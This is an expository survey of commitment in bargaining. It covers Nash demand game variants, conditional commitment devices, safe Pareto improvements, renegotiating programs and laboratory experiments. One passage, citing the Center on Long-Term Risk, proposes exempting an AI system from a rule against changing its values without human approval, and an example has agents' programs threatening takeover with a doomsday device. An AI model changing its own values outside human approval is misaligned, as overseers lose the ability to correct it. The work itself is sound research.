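In Anbarci and Boyd's game, if the agents' commitments overlap, the random draw described earlier takes place with probability p, and both agents get nothing with probability 1 − p. They find that the equilibrium that best withstands changes to the game always gives the agents the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares.

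A short calculation suggests why, assuming that the draw is equally likely to pick either demand. Suppose two demands fit exactly, and A's share is a. If A is going to create an overlap at all, it may as well ask for the most it could possibly use, which is M. It then gets M if the draw picks its own demand and a if the draw picks B's, so on average it gets p(M + a)/2. A has no reason to do this as long as

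a/M ≥ p/(2 − p).

B faces the same condition. As p rises, both agents need a larger fraction of their maximum to be satisfied with an exact fit. The last exact fit that still satisfies both is the one that maximizes the smaller of their two fractions, which on these pies is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

If both agents can use the whole pie, this is the even split, and it holds until p reaches two thirds. In the earlier example, B could use at most 50 units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares were 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B. Those shares hold until p reaches 80%, while a 50–50 split fails above two thirds because A would rather gamble on getting everything.

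Once p is too high for any exact fit to survive, both agents demand as much as they can and let the draw decide. Anbarci describes a laboratory experiment on this kind of rule, in which one bargainer had a built-in advantage. When the draw was nearly certain, the subjects made extreme demands and seldom agreed, as bargainers also tend to do when they expect an arbitrator to step in. Making the draw more likely also increased the favoured side's advantage. So an authority that makes the loss from an overlap too small ends up settling most disputes itself.

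The table shows the average shares for a small and a large overlap. B is the responder in probabilistic acceptance, and p is one half in the random draw.

| Rule for the overlap | A demands 52, B demands 50 | A demands 70, B demands 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| B accepts with a probability | just under 50, and 46.2 | just under 50, and 21.4 |
| Mutual cuts, r = 0 | 50 and 48 | 50 and 30 |
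| Mutual cuts, r = 1/2 | 48 and 46 | 30 and 10 |
| Greedier agent may revise | 48 and 52 | 30.6 and 56.9 |
| Random draw half the time | 25.5 and 24.5 | 30 and 20 |

Only the revision rule leaves the modest agent with more than the greedy one. The random draw destroys more of the pie with the small overlap than any rule except Nash's, because it destroys half on average however close the two demands were.

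An authority would still have to rely on the agents' expectations of each other. *Reasonable Nash demand games* examines versions of the game that satisfy conditions of reasonableness Steven Brams and Alan Taylor introduced in 1994. Agents cannot reach equal demands in any of these versions just by repeatedly ruling out weakly dominated demands.

### Who could put these rules into effect

B can adopt probabilistic acceptance without A's consent, but it needs a way to bind itself to the result of the random draw and to show A the policy in advance. An agent that bargains often could publish a record of how it has responded to past demands. An unknown agent that bargains only once would need something like a program that others can read.

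Mutual cuts require more, because each agent must be able to destroy what the other holds and must be bound to do so even when it gains nothing. The agents also have to settle on a penalty. Suppose A sets its r at 0.9 and B sets its r at 0.5. If their demands overlap, A falls short of its demand by 2.7 units for every unit of overlap, and B by 3.5. B should respond by choosing a safer demand, one with a 71% chance of fitting instead of the 50% it would accept if both had set r at 0.5. The harsher penalty helps A if B learns of it before choosing a demand, so each agent has a reason to announce one first. If both set r at 0.9, two demands of 51 leave each agent with 31 units, compared with 47 if both set it at 0.5.

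The revision rule and the random draw need either an authority over both agents, such as a court or an arbitrator, or a contract that the agents sign before making their demands. Two agents that expect to bargain as equals might well sign. But an agent that expects its opponent to yield to a demand for 80 has little reason to accept a rule that would limit it to 50, and without an authority, nobody can make it sign.

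## Commitments that depend on the other's commitment

Even without an authority or a signed contract, an agent can make its own commitment depend on what the other agent has committed to. For example, A might commit to demanding 50 units if B's commitment also aims at an even split, and everything otherwise. The benefit of such conditions depends on how well agents can do without them.

### Ruling out one's own options

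Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studies two-stage games in which players first rule out some of their own strategies and then play with those that remain. An agent dividing a pie might, for example, rule out every demand below 45. This is looser than sealing a single demand, because the agent can still respond to what the other has ruled out.

Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, show that every equilibrium of the original game survives the extra stage. Each player can rule out every action except its equilibrium action, which is already its best reply to the other's. When the players are dividing a pie, A can rule out everything except 80 while B rules out everything except 20, and the same works for every other pair of demands that adds up to 100.

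Most of their other results assume that payoffs change continuously with the agents' actions. Nash's demand game doesn't meet that assumption, because asking for one unit too many can leave both agents with nothing, but it can be checked directly. Suppose the agents are about to demand 45 each. B could have ruled out every demand except 55. Whatever else A has ruled out, it can still demand 45, and that would still have been its best choice, so B would have got 55 instead of 45. If they are about to demand 60 each, B could have ruled out everything except 40, and would have got 40 instead of nothing. So if nobody randomises, the stable pairs are the same as before: every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100, and the pair in which both agents demand everything.

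In some games, ruling out options makes both players better off. Bade and colleagues give the example of two countries that compete for mobile capital by keeping their taxes low. A treaty can bind each country to a range of tax rates. In their model, every outcome such a treaty can sustain, apart from the original equilibrium, is better for both countries than no treaty, though none is efficient. They also find that letting players rule out options over many rounds does not change which outcomes they can reach.

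*Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination* studies games in which the number of rounds depends on the players' choices, and finds a unique and efficient outcome in pure coordination games and stag hunts. In those games both players have the same favourite outcome, but two agents dividing a pie do not.

Unconditional commitments do not help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that binds itself to cooperate lets the other exploit it. Renou finds that they can lead to efficient play if the dilemma is repeated a finite number of times. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that an agent that commits to cooperating if and only if the other does the same gives the other a reason to cooperate.

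### Devices that read each other

Conditions of this kind can easily contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. They cannot both keep this promise, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Conditions can also leave the division undetermined. If A and B each promise to demand exactly what the other leaves, any two demands that add up to the whole keep both promises.

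Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each player's commitment depend on the other player's *device* instead of the other player's action. A device is a rule that specifies an action for every device the other player might choose. Each shop's advertisement would have to specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might place. Once both advertisements are in the newspaper, anyone can look up both prices, and neither price has to be known before the other.

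An even split of the pie needs only one device, which both agents can use:

*Device E: If the other agent has also chosen Device E, demand 50. Otherwise, demand 100.*

If both choose Device E, each gets 50. If only A chooses it, A demands 100 and B gets nothing, so B's best response is to choose it too.

The commitment folk theorem generalises this. For any two-player game with finitely many strategies, Kalai and colleagues construct a single set of commitment devices whose equilibria yield every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs. A pair is feasible if some joint choice of actions, possibly random, gives the players those payoffs on average. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure when the other tries to minimise its payoff. Players can still ignore the devices and play the original game. The theorem covers a pie divided into whole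 units, and Kalai and colleagues regard the extension to infinitely many strategies as straightforward.

When two agents divide the pie, individual rationality rules out no split, because either agent can hold the other to zero by demanding 100. An 80–20 split therefore works as well as an even one. A's device commits A to demanding 80 if B uses the matching device and 100 otherwise, while B's device commits B to demanding 20 if A uses its device and 100 otherwise.

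Conditional devices also add wasteful equilibria. In the plain demand game, demands of 45 and 45 are unstable because either agent could ask for 55. But if both agents use a device that demands 45 against a copy of itself and 100 against anything else, an agent that asks for 55 gets nothing. Devices of this kind could even sustain demands of 1 and 1. The folk theorem shows that conditional commitments can sustain a wide range of outcomes, so it gives agents very little guidance about what to commit to.

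### Choosing the same device

If A chooses Device E and B chooses a device designed to give B 80, neither device recognises the other, so both demand 100 and the agents get nothing.

This can happen even if the agents' aims are compatible. Suppose A would be content with 40 and chooses a device for a 40–60 split, while B chooses Device E. Under sealed demands, they would have asked for 40 and 50 and wasted only 10 units. With these devices they waste all 100, because each device punishes the other as a deviation.

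Kalai and colleagues compare the choice of devices to choosing from a large pile of contracts in an estate agent's office, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two signing the same contract without communication, but think it fairly likely if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. Agents that commit blind are in the first situation, because they don't talk before committing.

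If the agents can talk, a contract can also settle a dispute over who gets the larger share. Suppose A and B both want 80. They could sign a contract under which each seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, A gets 80 and B gets 20; otherwise, the shares are reversed. An agent that picks its number at random guarantees itself 50 units on average, whatever the other picks. Kalai and colleagues use a more general lottery of this kind to prove their theorem. Such a lottery removes the need for a trusted person to toss a coin, but the agents still have to sign the same contract.

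Devices that recognise only exact copies are also needlessly fragile, since two agents might aim for the same split but write their devices differently. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on a solution Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 for programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and does whatever the opponent does against it. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other's simulations, but the small chance of unconditional cooperation ensures that the simulations eventually stop and both programs cooperate.

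In bargaining over a pie of 100, a program could demand 50 with probability 1% and otherwise copy its opponent's demand. It would split the pie evenly with any program that worked the same way, even if the other's code was written differently. But copying doesn't resolve a disagreement about the split. Suppose B's program instead demands 60 with probability 1% and otherwise copies. If the programs draw their random numbers independently, each ends up demanding 50 about half the time and 60 the other half. The two demands fit within the pie only if both are 50, so they exceed it about three quarters of the time.

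### Hiding and revealing information

So far, the agents have known everything relevant about each other except their commitments. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each agent's device also determines whether the agent reveals private information, depending on the other's device.

In their example, country 1 offers to divide some territory with country 2, which either accepts or goes to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. Suppose the territory is worth 100 units and goes to the winner, each side loses 10 units by fighting, and country 2 wins 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. A strong country 2 expects 60 units from war, and a weak one expects 20.

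Country 1 can offer 60, which country 2 will accept whether its army is strong or weak, or 20, which country 2 will accept only if its army is weak. Country 1 does better by offering 20 if the chance of a strong army is below two thirds. If it offers 20 and the army is strong, the countries go to war and lose 20 units between them.

Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, because showing its strength would get it an offer of 60, no more than it expects from war, and it would suffer the attack as well.

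A conditional device solves this problem. Country 2 can commit to admit the inspectors only on the condition that country 1's device commits country 1 to leave the weak point alone and offer a strong opponent, say, 70 units. Country 1 then keeps 30 units instead of the 20 it would expect from war, and country 2 gets 70 instead of 60.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. Earlier work by Françoise Forges allowed only outcomes in which no agent would gain by lying about its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition because their devices verify what the agents disclose. Without the condition, the agents can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium. The proof also relies on devices that withhold information from an agent that departs from the plan, so that it cannot use the information to protect itself from punishment.

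They also describe programs that could implement the idea, but these sometimes cooperate unconditionally, so an opponent can exploit them slightly. A program's code may also contain the private information, so they suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box. The copies read each other's code and report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

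The countries still have to aim for the same division. If the army is strong, any offer from 60 to 80 would leave both at least as well off as war. With information, they know how much there is to divide, but they can still disagree about how to divide it.

### The trouble with a promise to withdraw

An agent could promise to withdraw its commitment, rather than punish the other side, if the two sides' commitments are incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that the other side could exploit this promise.

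Suppose B commits to 60 but adds a clause under which it will accept whatever is left if A's commitment is incompatible. If A can read the clause before making its own commitment, A can demand 99 instead of settling for 40, and B will accept 1. B might as well not have committed, because the clause removes its commitment in exactly the cases where B needs it.

B could instead fall back on a fixed share, such as 40. This would limit what A could take from it but still give A a reason to demand 60 instead of 40. Device E gives the other agent no reason to demand more, but it destroys the whole pie after an honest mistake. Ideally, a conditional commitment would reduce the losses from conflict without making conflict more attractive to either agent.

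### Making conflict cheaper without changing the demands

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2021. The Center on Long-Term Risk summarises the usual method as making conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were as harmful as before.

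One way to do this is with a *surrogate goal*. Suppose B might threaten to burn down A's warehouse. A could send a delegate to bargain for it and make the delegate care as much about a cheap vase as about the warehouse. The delegate is then as likely to give in to a threat against the vase as to one against the warehouse. If B would also lose less by breaking the vase than by burning down the warehouse, B has a reason to threaten the vase instead. B is about as likely to get what it wants as before, but if it carries out its threat, A loses only a vase.

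In Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, agents have delegates play a game for them. The agents don't know how the delegates will play and don't assign probabilities to the possibilities. They look for a new game to give the delegates that, under some mild assumptions, would leave everyone at least as well off however the delegates played. One of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples is a demand game, which the Center on Long-Term Risk compares to a surrogate goal on both sides.

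In the version of Chicken with demands of 40 and 60, making overlapping demands less harmful helps only if the delegates bargain as before. Suppose each delegate demands 60 a third of the time, and overlapping demands leave both sides with nothing. Each side then gets 40 units on average. If overlapping demands instead leave each side with 20, and the delegates still demand 60 a third of the time, the average rises to 42.2. But delegates that respond to the smaller loss demand 60 half the time, as they did under the mutual cuts, and the average falls back to 40.

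Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use a separate "token game" and a function that turns its outcomes into outcomes of the original game. To divide the pie, delegates might bargain over 100 tokens under Nash's rule. If they demand 60 and 40 tokens, the agents get 60 and 40 units of the pie. If the demands overlap, the delegates get no tokens, but the agents still get 20 units each. Delegates that care only about tokens have as much reason as before to avoid an overlap.

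To use these methods, the agents have to agree on the change, but they don't have to agree on what is fair. The methods preserve each side's bargaining power, since neither has to make a smaller demand.

### Renegotiating demands of 50 and 80

DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) study programs that can renegotiate after a clash. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents, A and B, are deciding what values to give a successor. They submit their programs to a central server at the same time. A's original program demands 50%, and B's demands 80%. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over, and B's program will also trigger a doomsday device.

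With renegotiation added, the programs work as follows:

1. Each checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. If it is not, the program behaves exactly as the original would have.
2. If both are renegotiation programs, they still demand 50 and 80, so their demands overlap by 30.
3. Each then proposes an outcome that is better for both than the original conflict. Here, both propose that the agents try to take over without using a doomsday device.
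4. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. If not, the original conflict goes ahead.

The agents still fight, but by less destructive means. Neither has lowered its demand, and neither risks being exploited by an opponent that refuses to renegotiate.

But the proposals may not match. A might suggest a takeover contest without the device while B suggests a lottery, and each might prefer its own proposal. This is called the selection problem, and it resembles the original disagreement, except that the agents are now choosing among improvements.

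DiGiovanni and colleagues address this problem by letting each program offer a set of outcomes. A includes only outcomes that are no better for B than fully conceding to A's demand would have been, and B applies the same limit to A. If A demands 50 and B demands 80, B would have got 50 by conceding and A would have got 20, so A's set gives B at most 50 and B's set gives A at most 20.

A therefore offers outcomes in which B gets no more than 50, and B offers outcomes in which A gets no more than 20. On a simple pie, 20 for A and 50 for B is clearly the best outcome for both among those that both offer. The agents can settle on it without agreeing about fairness. They waste 30 units, the size of the overlap, instead of the whole pie.

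Without the limit, an agent could gain by provoking a clash. If A were willing to give B 60 after a clash, B would rather clash than accept the 50 that A's demand leaves it. Under certain conditions, each agent prefers to use this method, and neither does worse than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand.

These conditions include assumptions about what agents believe and what each can verify about how the other would have acted in different circumstances. It is less clear that agents would want to take part if one of them committed first. The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that agents might avoid looking closely at each other's programs, for fear of being exploited, and rely instead on rough signs of how an opponent bargains. An agent that refused to renegotiate could then demand more from opponents that looked willing to, so being willing would put an agent at a disadvantage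 even against one that never renegotiated.

### Whether softer conflict raises demands

The guarantee compares outcomes for a given pair of demands, but agents may choose larger demands if they know a clash will do them less harm. The fallback of 20 and 50 equals the outcome of the mutual cuts with r = 0, where an agent could ask for too much without reducing its own share.

Suppose B thinks there is a 55% chance that A will yield to a demand for 80 and a 45% chance that A will insist on 50. Without renegotiation, B gets nothing if the demands clash, so demanding 80 yields an average of 44 and B does better by demanding 50, which it is sure to get. If B can count on getting 50 after a clash, demanding 80 yields an average of 66.5. Even a fallback of 15 would raise the average to 50.75, making the larger demand slightly better for B.

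If both agents reason this way, both may demand 100. An agent that fully concedes to a demand for 100 gets nothing, so a guarantee of doing no worse than that has no value.

An agent can protect itself by renegotiating only with opponents that would demand at least as much without renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two versions of this condition. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other agent takes part in the improvement. The programs in the example satisfy this, since one demands 50 from every opponent and the other demands 80.

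But B may have chosen 80 because it expected most opponents to renegotiate. *Foreknowledge independence* rules this out by also requiring that an agent's demand not depend on whether it expects the other to take part. This condition is probably harder to verify, because A may be able to read B's program but not see why B wrote it that way. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an open question which condition agents would insist on.

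The order of decisions may also matter. If A makes its delegate care about the vase before anyone decides what to demand, the delegate has something to lose from a clash and a reason to keep its demands moderate. If A chooses the demand first, knowing that only a vase will be at risk, it has much less reason for restraint. So agents may need to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments, which gives them a new reason to act early.

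Developers might also rule out these improvements by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal when it cannot consult anyone, and suggests an exception for such cases.

### Better than the default, but not necessarily best

Oesterheld has identified a gap in the argument for safe Pareto improvements. Even if a change is better for everyone than the default way of bargaining, an agent might prefer a third option to both.

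In the example of the delegates who demand 40 or 60, each side gets 40 units on average by default. If an overlap leaves each side with 20 instead of nothing and the delegates play as before, each side gets 42.2, which both prefer to the default. But suppose A replaces its delegate with one that always demands 60, while B's delegate plays as before. If the softer rule for overlaps still applies, A gets ⅔ × 60 + ⅓ × 20 = 46.7, and B gets only 33.3, less than the default.

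Under the original rule, a delegate that always demanded 60 would have earned A only 40 units, the same as before. The softer rule makes the switch profitable. So to justify accepting the change, B must show that it is better than the default for both sides and also have some assurance that A won't switch to a more aggressive delegate.

One possible answer is for agents to settle how conflicts will end before deciding what else to commit to. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead look for changes that are improvements whatever programs the agents started with. A delegate that always demands 60 is then just another starting point, and no strategy has to be singled out as the default. This deals with Oesterheld's objection more directly, but agents may still choose more aggressive starting points because they expect the improvement.

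### Keeping commitments tentative

Another approach gives agents time to notice that their commitments clash. Under the Boomerang protocol, agents register commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, that records when each one arrives. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and until then the agent can withdraw it. If the delay is longer than the agents need to verify each other's commitments, they can no longer lock in incompatible demands without knowing it.

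Each agent submits its final decision in encrypted form before the delay ends and reveals it afterwards. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own commitment becomes binding after the other's.

Suppose the delay is one minute. A registers a demand for 60, and a second later B registers a demand for 60 without having seen A's. Both then learn what has happened. Since B was later, it can submit the decision "withdraw if A keeps its demand", and take the remaining 40 if it has to. B's payoffs are as follows:

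| | A keeps its demand | A withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **B keeps its demand** | 0 | 60 |
| **B withdraws if A keeps its demand** | 40 | 60 |

The conditional decision is never worse for B and is sometimes better. A can predict this and keep its demand, so they divide the pie 60–40 instead of getting nothing.

Agents might still race to make their final decisions, because an agent that could prove it had decided to keep its demand would pressure the other. The protocol discourages this by keeping decisions secret and letting anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. An agent might also submit its encrypted decision immediately, to hint that it won't withdraw. Banning submissions during the first part of the delay would prevent that.

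The protocol therefore largely avoids a race at the deadline, but it leaves one at the start. The agent that registers first gets the advantage, and these rules don't limit its demand to 60. If A registers a demand for 99, B still gets 1 unit instead of nothing by deciding conditionally. B might deter A with a policy of refusing unfair demands, but then B might have to keep its own demand and accept a clash.

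Further bargaining can bring back some pressure at the deadline. An extra rule lets B respond if it thinks of an outcome that both would prefer. B can commit to that outcome on the condition that A withdraws its commitment, and A can make its decision depend on B's new commitment. But A can also reject the offer and hold out for a better one until A's commitment is about to become binding. If A waits too long, B may have no time to make another offer. An earlier cut-off for offers would help, but the last offer before the cut-off would be an ultimatum.

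The protocol also works only if agents can't easily commit elsewhere. An agent could tell everyone its decision and pay a trusted intermediary to encrypt and submit it, so that nobody else had the proof needed to cancel the commitment. It could also bind itself outside the system. An agent that expected to register second would have a strong reason to do so, because its opponent would then face an unconditional demand with no delay.

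## How people and learning agents commit in experiments

Several models predict that an agent able to bind itself will claim nearly the whole pie, and Ellingsen and Miettinen's model predicts frequent conflict if both agents can bind themselves. But in laboratory experiments where both sides have to commit without seeing the other's commitment, most people ask for about half, and they clash less often as they gain experience.

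### Dividing 12 euros

The experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen tests blind commitment most directly. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and made each one a proposer or a responder for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. Each pair had 12 euros to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the responder set a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer couldn't see. In the second group, the proposer saw this minimum before making an offer, so it worked as a commitment. In the third group, both sides committed at the same time before the proposer made an offer.

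The theory predicts that a purely selfish responder commits to 10 euros in either commitment game and that the proposer doesn't commit.

No responder ever committed to 10 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen's regression puts the average commitment at about 6.4 euros, but it treats a choice of 6 as anything from 6 to just under 7, so the simple average was probably closer to 6. When only responders could commit, about 80% of the experienced ones chose 5 or 6 euros. When both sides could commit, nearly everyone in either role ended up choosing 5 or 6, so proposers did commit, contrary to the prediction.

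By the last round, responders earned about 6 euros in both commitment games, compared with 3.6 in the ultimatum game. Proposers earned about 6 euros in all three games, so the responders' gain came almost entirely from deals that would otherwise have failed. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ultimatum game when only responders could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could. According to the paper's conclusion, responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but the difference was not significant in the paper's own test.

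These benefits took time to appear. Extended back to the first round, the estimated trends suggest that two players who both committed blind earned only about 9 of the 12 euros between them, slightly less than players in the ultimatum game. That would mean about three pairs in ten failed to agree. The first round is a better guide than the last to how two strangers would do if they committed only once.

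Some of the early clashes may have come from different ideas of fairness. Chlaß and Miettinen mention two fair divisions. One gives each player 6 euros. The other gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5, which leaves each 5 euros better off than with no deal. If a proposer commits to 7 and a responder commits to 6, their claims exceed the total by 1 euro, and together they lose the 10 euros they would have gained from a deal.

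### Why responders stopped at half

Chlaß and Miettinen doubt that a simple dislike of unequal outcomes explains these results. Responders who could commit had almost the same advantage as proposers in the ultimatum game, but proposers kept about 60% of the pie on average. Random mistakes can't explain the whole pattern either. If people merely chose better options more often than worse ones, proposers would have made smaller commitments than responders, because a proposer gains nothing by committing and might lose a deal. But in the last round, the two sides' commitments were indistinguishable.

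They prefer two other explanations. The first is reciprocity. In their model, a player who can no longer get half the pie becomes spiteful and counts part of the other side's earnings, say two thirds, as a personal loss. If the responder commits to 7, the proposer can keep 5, but subtracting two thirds of 7 leaves about 0.3. The proposer would rather have the 2 euros available without a deal. If the responder commits to 6, the proposer isn't spiteful and accepts. A responder who foresees this commits to exactly 6.

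A responder with the same degree of spite accepts 4 euros in the ultimatum game and leaves the proposer 8, so the model fits both games with a single value for spite. But this doesn't really imply that responders use their advantage less than proposers do. A responder who gets 6 euros gains 6, because they would have had nothing without a deal. A proposer who keeps 8 also gains 6, because they would have had 2.

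Measured by gains, responders who could commit were at least as demanding as proposers in the ultimatum game. Those proposers kept about 7.2 euros on average, a gain of 5.2, while the responders asked for a gain of about 6. Chlaß and Miettinen's original hypothesis is about gains, but their discussion of the results seems to compare shares of the whole 12 euros. It is still unclear why players in either role seldom tried to take nearly everything. In the ultimatum game, only seven proposers ever asked for 10 euros or more.

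The second explanation is that people care about equal opportunities as well as equal payoffs. A responder in the ultimatum game can only accept or reject, while the proposer can choose among many divisions. On this view, the player with fewer real options expects money as compensation, and a commitment makes the players' options more equal.

After the game, Chlaß and Miettinen tested this by giving the students a questionnaire about moral reasoning. The results support the theory only weakly. When only responders could commit, proposers who reasoned in terms of equal rights claimed less for themselves, as the theory predicts. But in the ultimatum game, proposers who reasoned this way initially claimed more, and the effect faded to about zero only in the last round. Responders' answers didn't predict their behaviour in the commitment games.

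Neither explanation is needed for the last rounds of the game in which both sides committed. A proposer who is nearly certain that the responder will commit to 6 loses almost nothing by also committing to 6, so even selfish players could settle there. The even split was easy to find, and the students came from the same university and saw the results of every round. Half of them earned 11 euros or less for the whole session. We can't learn much from the experiment about agents who disagree about what an even split is, or who could gain far more by holding out.

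### Refusing demands that people can see

Committing first would gain little if people usually refused large demands they had seen. Poulsen and Roos studied this in Copenhagen, where 254 students bargained over 100 points in each of 15 rounds, with changing partners. In the simplest of their four games, player A made a demand, and player B saw it before making their own. B could refuse by asking for more than A had left, and then both got nothing.

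The table compares how often B accepted with the acceptance rates that Yudkowsky's probabilistic rule recommends.

| A demands | B accepted | A's average payoff | Highest acceptance rate at which A gains nothing over an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 78% | 50.7 | 77% |
| 70 | 68% | 47.6 | 71% |
| 75 | 65% | 48.8 | 67% |
| 80 | 30% | 24.0 | 62.5% |

For demands from 65 to 75, the students' acceptance rates were within about three percentage points of the rates that make A no better off than with half. The students were much harsher towards a demand for 80. They had presumably never heard of the rule, though, and the averages combine people who would always refuse with people who would always accept.

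Overall, A earned 48.9 points per round and B earned 34.6. Moving first gave A an advantage over B, but A still earned slightly less than it would have from an even split. B's refusals reduced B's own earnings and left A with very little to gain from large demands. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, calculates that a demand of 60 earned A the most.

Fischer and colleagues found that players in A's position reduced their demands as they gained experience. When B had a 90% chance of seeing the demand, their estimated average demand fell from about 62 units at the start to 56 after 60 rounds. In the Jena ultimatum game, by contrast, proposers gradually asked for more, and responders became willing to accept less.

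People also bargain differently when the other side will see their demand than when it won't. *Is there As-if-Bargaining?* compares the ultimatum game with Nash's demand game while varying what the players get if they fail to agree. Average demands differed between the two games, and so did players' reactions to changes in these payoffs. Only a minority of subjects played both games the same way.

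A related experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong (2024) varied what responders knew about the proposer's commitment. As Chlaß and Miettinen describe it, responders chose both a minimum acceptable offer and a cost they would pay for accepting less. If the cost was high enough, backing down was never worthwhile. Proposers saw both choices before making an offer, and conceded more to responders for whom backing down was too costly.

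In Chen, Wang and Zong's experiment, proposers could commit too, and some responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. This knowledge did not change what responders committed to. In Jena, responders committed to about a third of a euro less when proposers could also commit. The two results are compatible because the Jena experiment varied whether proposers could commit, while Chen, Wang and Zong varied whether responders knew of the proposer's commitment. Chen, Wang and Zong also let responders choose a weak commitment and back down later, which was impossible in Jena.

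If responders generally ignore commitments they have seen, proposers have less reason to commit first. But blind commitments would still be unsafe, because responders who ignore a large demand will clash with it whether or not they have seen it.

### Learning not to look

In another of their games, Poulsen and Roos let B decide in advance whether to see A's demand, and told A what B had decided. Fewer than 40% of the players in B's role refused to look in the first round, but more than 85% refused by the end.

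B earned more by refusing to look at A's demand. When A knew that B wouldn't look, both players demanded exactly 50 almost 90% of the time. They agreed in 356 of 382 encounters, and each earned about 46 points on average. When B chose to look, A demanded 63 on average, and B earned only 31.

A also demanded more than in the game where B had no choice about seeing the demand. Poulsen suggests that A took B's decision to look as a sign that B would give way. The higher demands led to more refusals, so the players together earned 77 of the 100 points, compared with 84 when B had no choice.

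B took time to learn this because people usually benefit from more information. Players were more likely to refuse to look if they had earned more by refusing in earlier rounds, although their understanding of the game also seems to have improved. A person who bargains only once has no such experience to learn from.

Refusing to look was a mistake for B when A couldn't see whether B had refused. A demanded about 60 whatever B did. When B refused to look, B usually asked for about half, and the two earned an average of 45 points between them, compared with 80 when B looked. Players mostly understood this from the start, and by the later rounds only about one in ten refused to look. This supports Schelling's warning about commitments that the other side doesn't know about.

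### Moving first without being seen

In that last game, B decided whether to look, and then A chose a demand. In a fourth game, A chose first. A couldn't see B's decision in either game, so the order should not have mattered. But some experiments found that people respond to the order of moves even when they cannot see the other player's move. Poulsen cites Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) on this effect, which some researchers call "virtual observability".

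Poulsen and Roos found that whether B decided before or after A had at most a temporary effect. Players in B's role refused to look 18% of the time when they decided before A and 11% when they decided after A, but there was hardly any difference from about the ninth round on. A's average demand was about 60 in both games. Inexperienced players may behave as if an earlier decision could influence someone who doesn't know about it, but in this experiment they soon stopped.

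Poulsen and Roos suggest some reasons why the effect was so weak. Looking was at least as good for B as not looking, whatever A had demanded, and the players already had different roles, so they didn't need the order of moves to work out who should give way. In Nash's demand game, both players are in the same position and neither has a demand that is always best. The order of moves might matter more there, even if neither player can see what the other has done.

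### Committing through a delegate

A responder can commit indirectly by hiring a delegate who has a reason to refuse low offers. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested this with an ultimatum game. According to Poulsen, the responder chose how much the delegate would earn for each possible share of the money and couldn't change these terms later. If the responder pays the delegate only for securing a large share, the delegate gains nothing by accepting less.

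When the proposer could see these terms, responders received 48.8% of the money and proposers 39.4%, compared with 39.2% and 49.2% without delegates. Failed deals wasted about 12% of the money in both cases. Here, unlike in Jena, commitment helped responders at the expense of proposers.

Still, no responder chose to pay the delegate only for bringing back the largest possible share, although those terms would have been best against a purely selfish proposer. Poulsen attributes this restraint to concerns about fairness and a fear of provoking the other side. That fear was probably reasonable, because in a related experiment by Poulsen and Tan, many proposers who knew that the responder had set the highest possible minimum still offered less.

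Fershtman and Gneezy found that responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate with secret terms than when they had none, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer.

Proposers also gained by using delegates, even though they could already commit by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Fershtman and Gneezy suggest that responders were reluctant to punish a greedy proposer because refusing the offer would also leave the delegate with nothing. The higher share that a delegate wins therefore isn't always evidence that people respect a commitment.

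### Whether people hurry

Kokotajlo's argument implies that people should want to commit as early as possible. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006) tested a version of this choice with two firms deciding how much to produce. As Poulsen and Roos describe it, each firm could choose its output in the first period or wait until the second. Choosing early was the better option whatever the other firm did, but a substantial share of subjects waited, and this share fell only slowly as subjects gained experience.

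The subjects may have disliked the unequal profits that early commitment could produce, or wanted to know what the other firm would do before deciding. Poulsen and Roos add that the game was complicated, since the subjects had to learn how output affected profits as well as when to move. So the experiment shows that people don't always commit early when it would benefit them, but it can't show how they would behave once they fully understood the advantage of moving first.

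### Agents that learn to commit

Zhu and colleagues studied commitments between artificial agents that learn from rewards. At each step of their game, every agent proposes an action for itself. All the agents then see the proposals and decide whether to commit to them. If everyone commits, the agents carry out their proposals; otherwise, each agent is free to choose any action.

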